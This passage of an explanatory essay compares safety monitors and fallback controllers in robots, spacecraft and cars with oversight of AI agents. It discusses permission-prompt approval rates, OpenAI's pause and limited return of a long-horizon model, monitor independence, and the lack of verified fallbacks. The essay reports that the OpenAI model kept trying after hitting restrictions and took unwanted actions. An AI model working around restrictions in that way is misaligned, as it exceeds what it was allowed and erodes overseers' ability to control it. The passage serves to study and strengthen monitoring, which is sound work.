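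These results suggest that the fallback is much weaker than the monitor it replaces. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. A prompt that follows three blocks might also get more attention than a routine one, but the study didn't examine this.

A user who has to take over might make a better decision if the agent presents its whole plan instead of asking about one command at a time. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, though some of those rejections probably concern preferences rather than safety.

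### OpenAI's pause and limited return

A developer can also take a model out of use entirely, much as a monitor puts a robot into safe mode. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they encountered a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes took unwanted actions that the company's tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and then prepared a return:

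1. It turned the incidents into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue if it was a false alarm.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.
5. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards active.
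6. It restored limited access under continued monitoring.

Reviewing the whole sequence of actions can catch an unacceptable result even when each action is acceptable on its own. CUSUM has a similar advantage over counting alarms, because it adds up deviations that may each be too small to trigger an alarm.

In the replay, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low in severity. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after the model's return. Unlike the evidence in the four research papers, this evidence comes partly from real use. But OpenAI assessed its own safeguards and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The model's behaviour is also partly random, so it may not repeat an unwanted action in a replay, and a replayed session without problems doesn't prove that a safeguard works.

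The replay repeats known failures, much like the final check on Proba-3. But Proba-3's operators had corrected a specific software fault, whereas a model's tendency to work around restrictions may take a different form next time. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that a developer who patches one such problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI answers that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so tests must be combined with limited use, monitoring and the ability to pause. These measures limit the damage from a new kind of failure if the monitor detects it early enough.

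Pausing access also doesn't protect against risks that arise while a model is in training. In a later statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

### Which engineering lessons carry over

Rules that only count events transfer well from other autonomous systems to AI agents, because they need no model of the agent or its surroundings. Coding agents already use confirmation, latches and cautious responses to missing signals. Baselines are harder to transfer. If a robot does the same job all day, a rise in its error rate from 5% to 10% suggests that something has changed. An agent may repair a program and then compare suppliers, and the normal rate of failed calls may differ between the two tasks. The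 monitor would need a separate baseline for each kind of task, and new baselines whenever the developer updates the model.

Bansal and colleagues require a car's monitor to be independent of what it monitors. This is also harder to achieve for agents built on language models. If an agent and its monitor are both language models and read the same misleading document, they may make the same mistake. A monitor given only the user's request and the proposed action does not read that document, but it may lack the information to assess the action.

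Agents have a partial counterpart to the recoverable region. The robot's monitor has to act before the braking distance runs out, and an agent's monitor has to act before the next irreversible action. Suppose the stock agent sends an order in one of every 20 steps on average, and the monitor takes 7.8 steps to detect drift, as in Or's experiment. In about a third of cases, at least one order would go out before the monitor reacts. The designer could hold each order for 15 steps, which has the same purpose as a longer switching distance, but the delay wouldn't suit an urgent order.

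The biggest gap is that agents lack a verified fallback controller. The robot's fallback only has to follow a line and brake, and equations show from which states it can do so safely. The usual fallbacks for an agent have no such proof. A second language model may be available when the first is not, but it is no better verified. A user asked to approve an action can misjudge the request or approve it without reading it. Engineers can verify that an agent without access rights can make no further changes, but they cannot verify that its unfinished work is harmless.

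A verified fallback is more realistic where the agent works inside a system designed to support one. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which they either complete or cancel as a whole. If the stock agent fails halfway through a price update made as a transaction, the database can restore all the old prices. In a mobile network, tested local programs can keep the radio equipment running without the language model. No such mechanism can recall an email that a supplier has already read.
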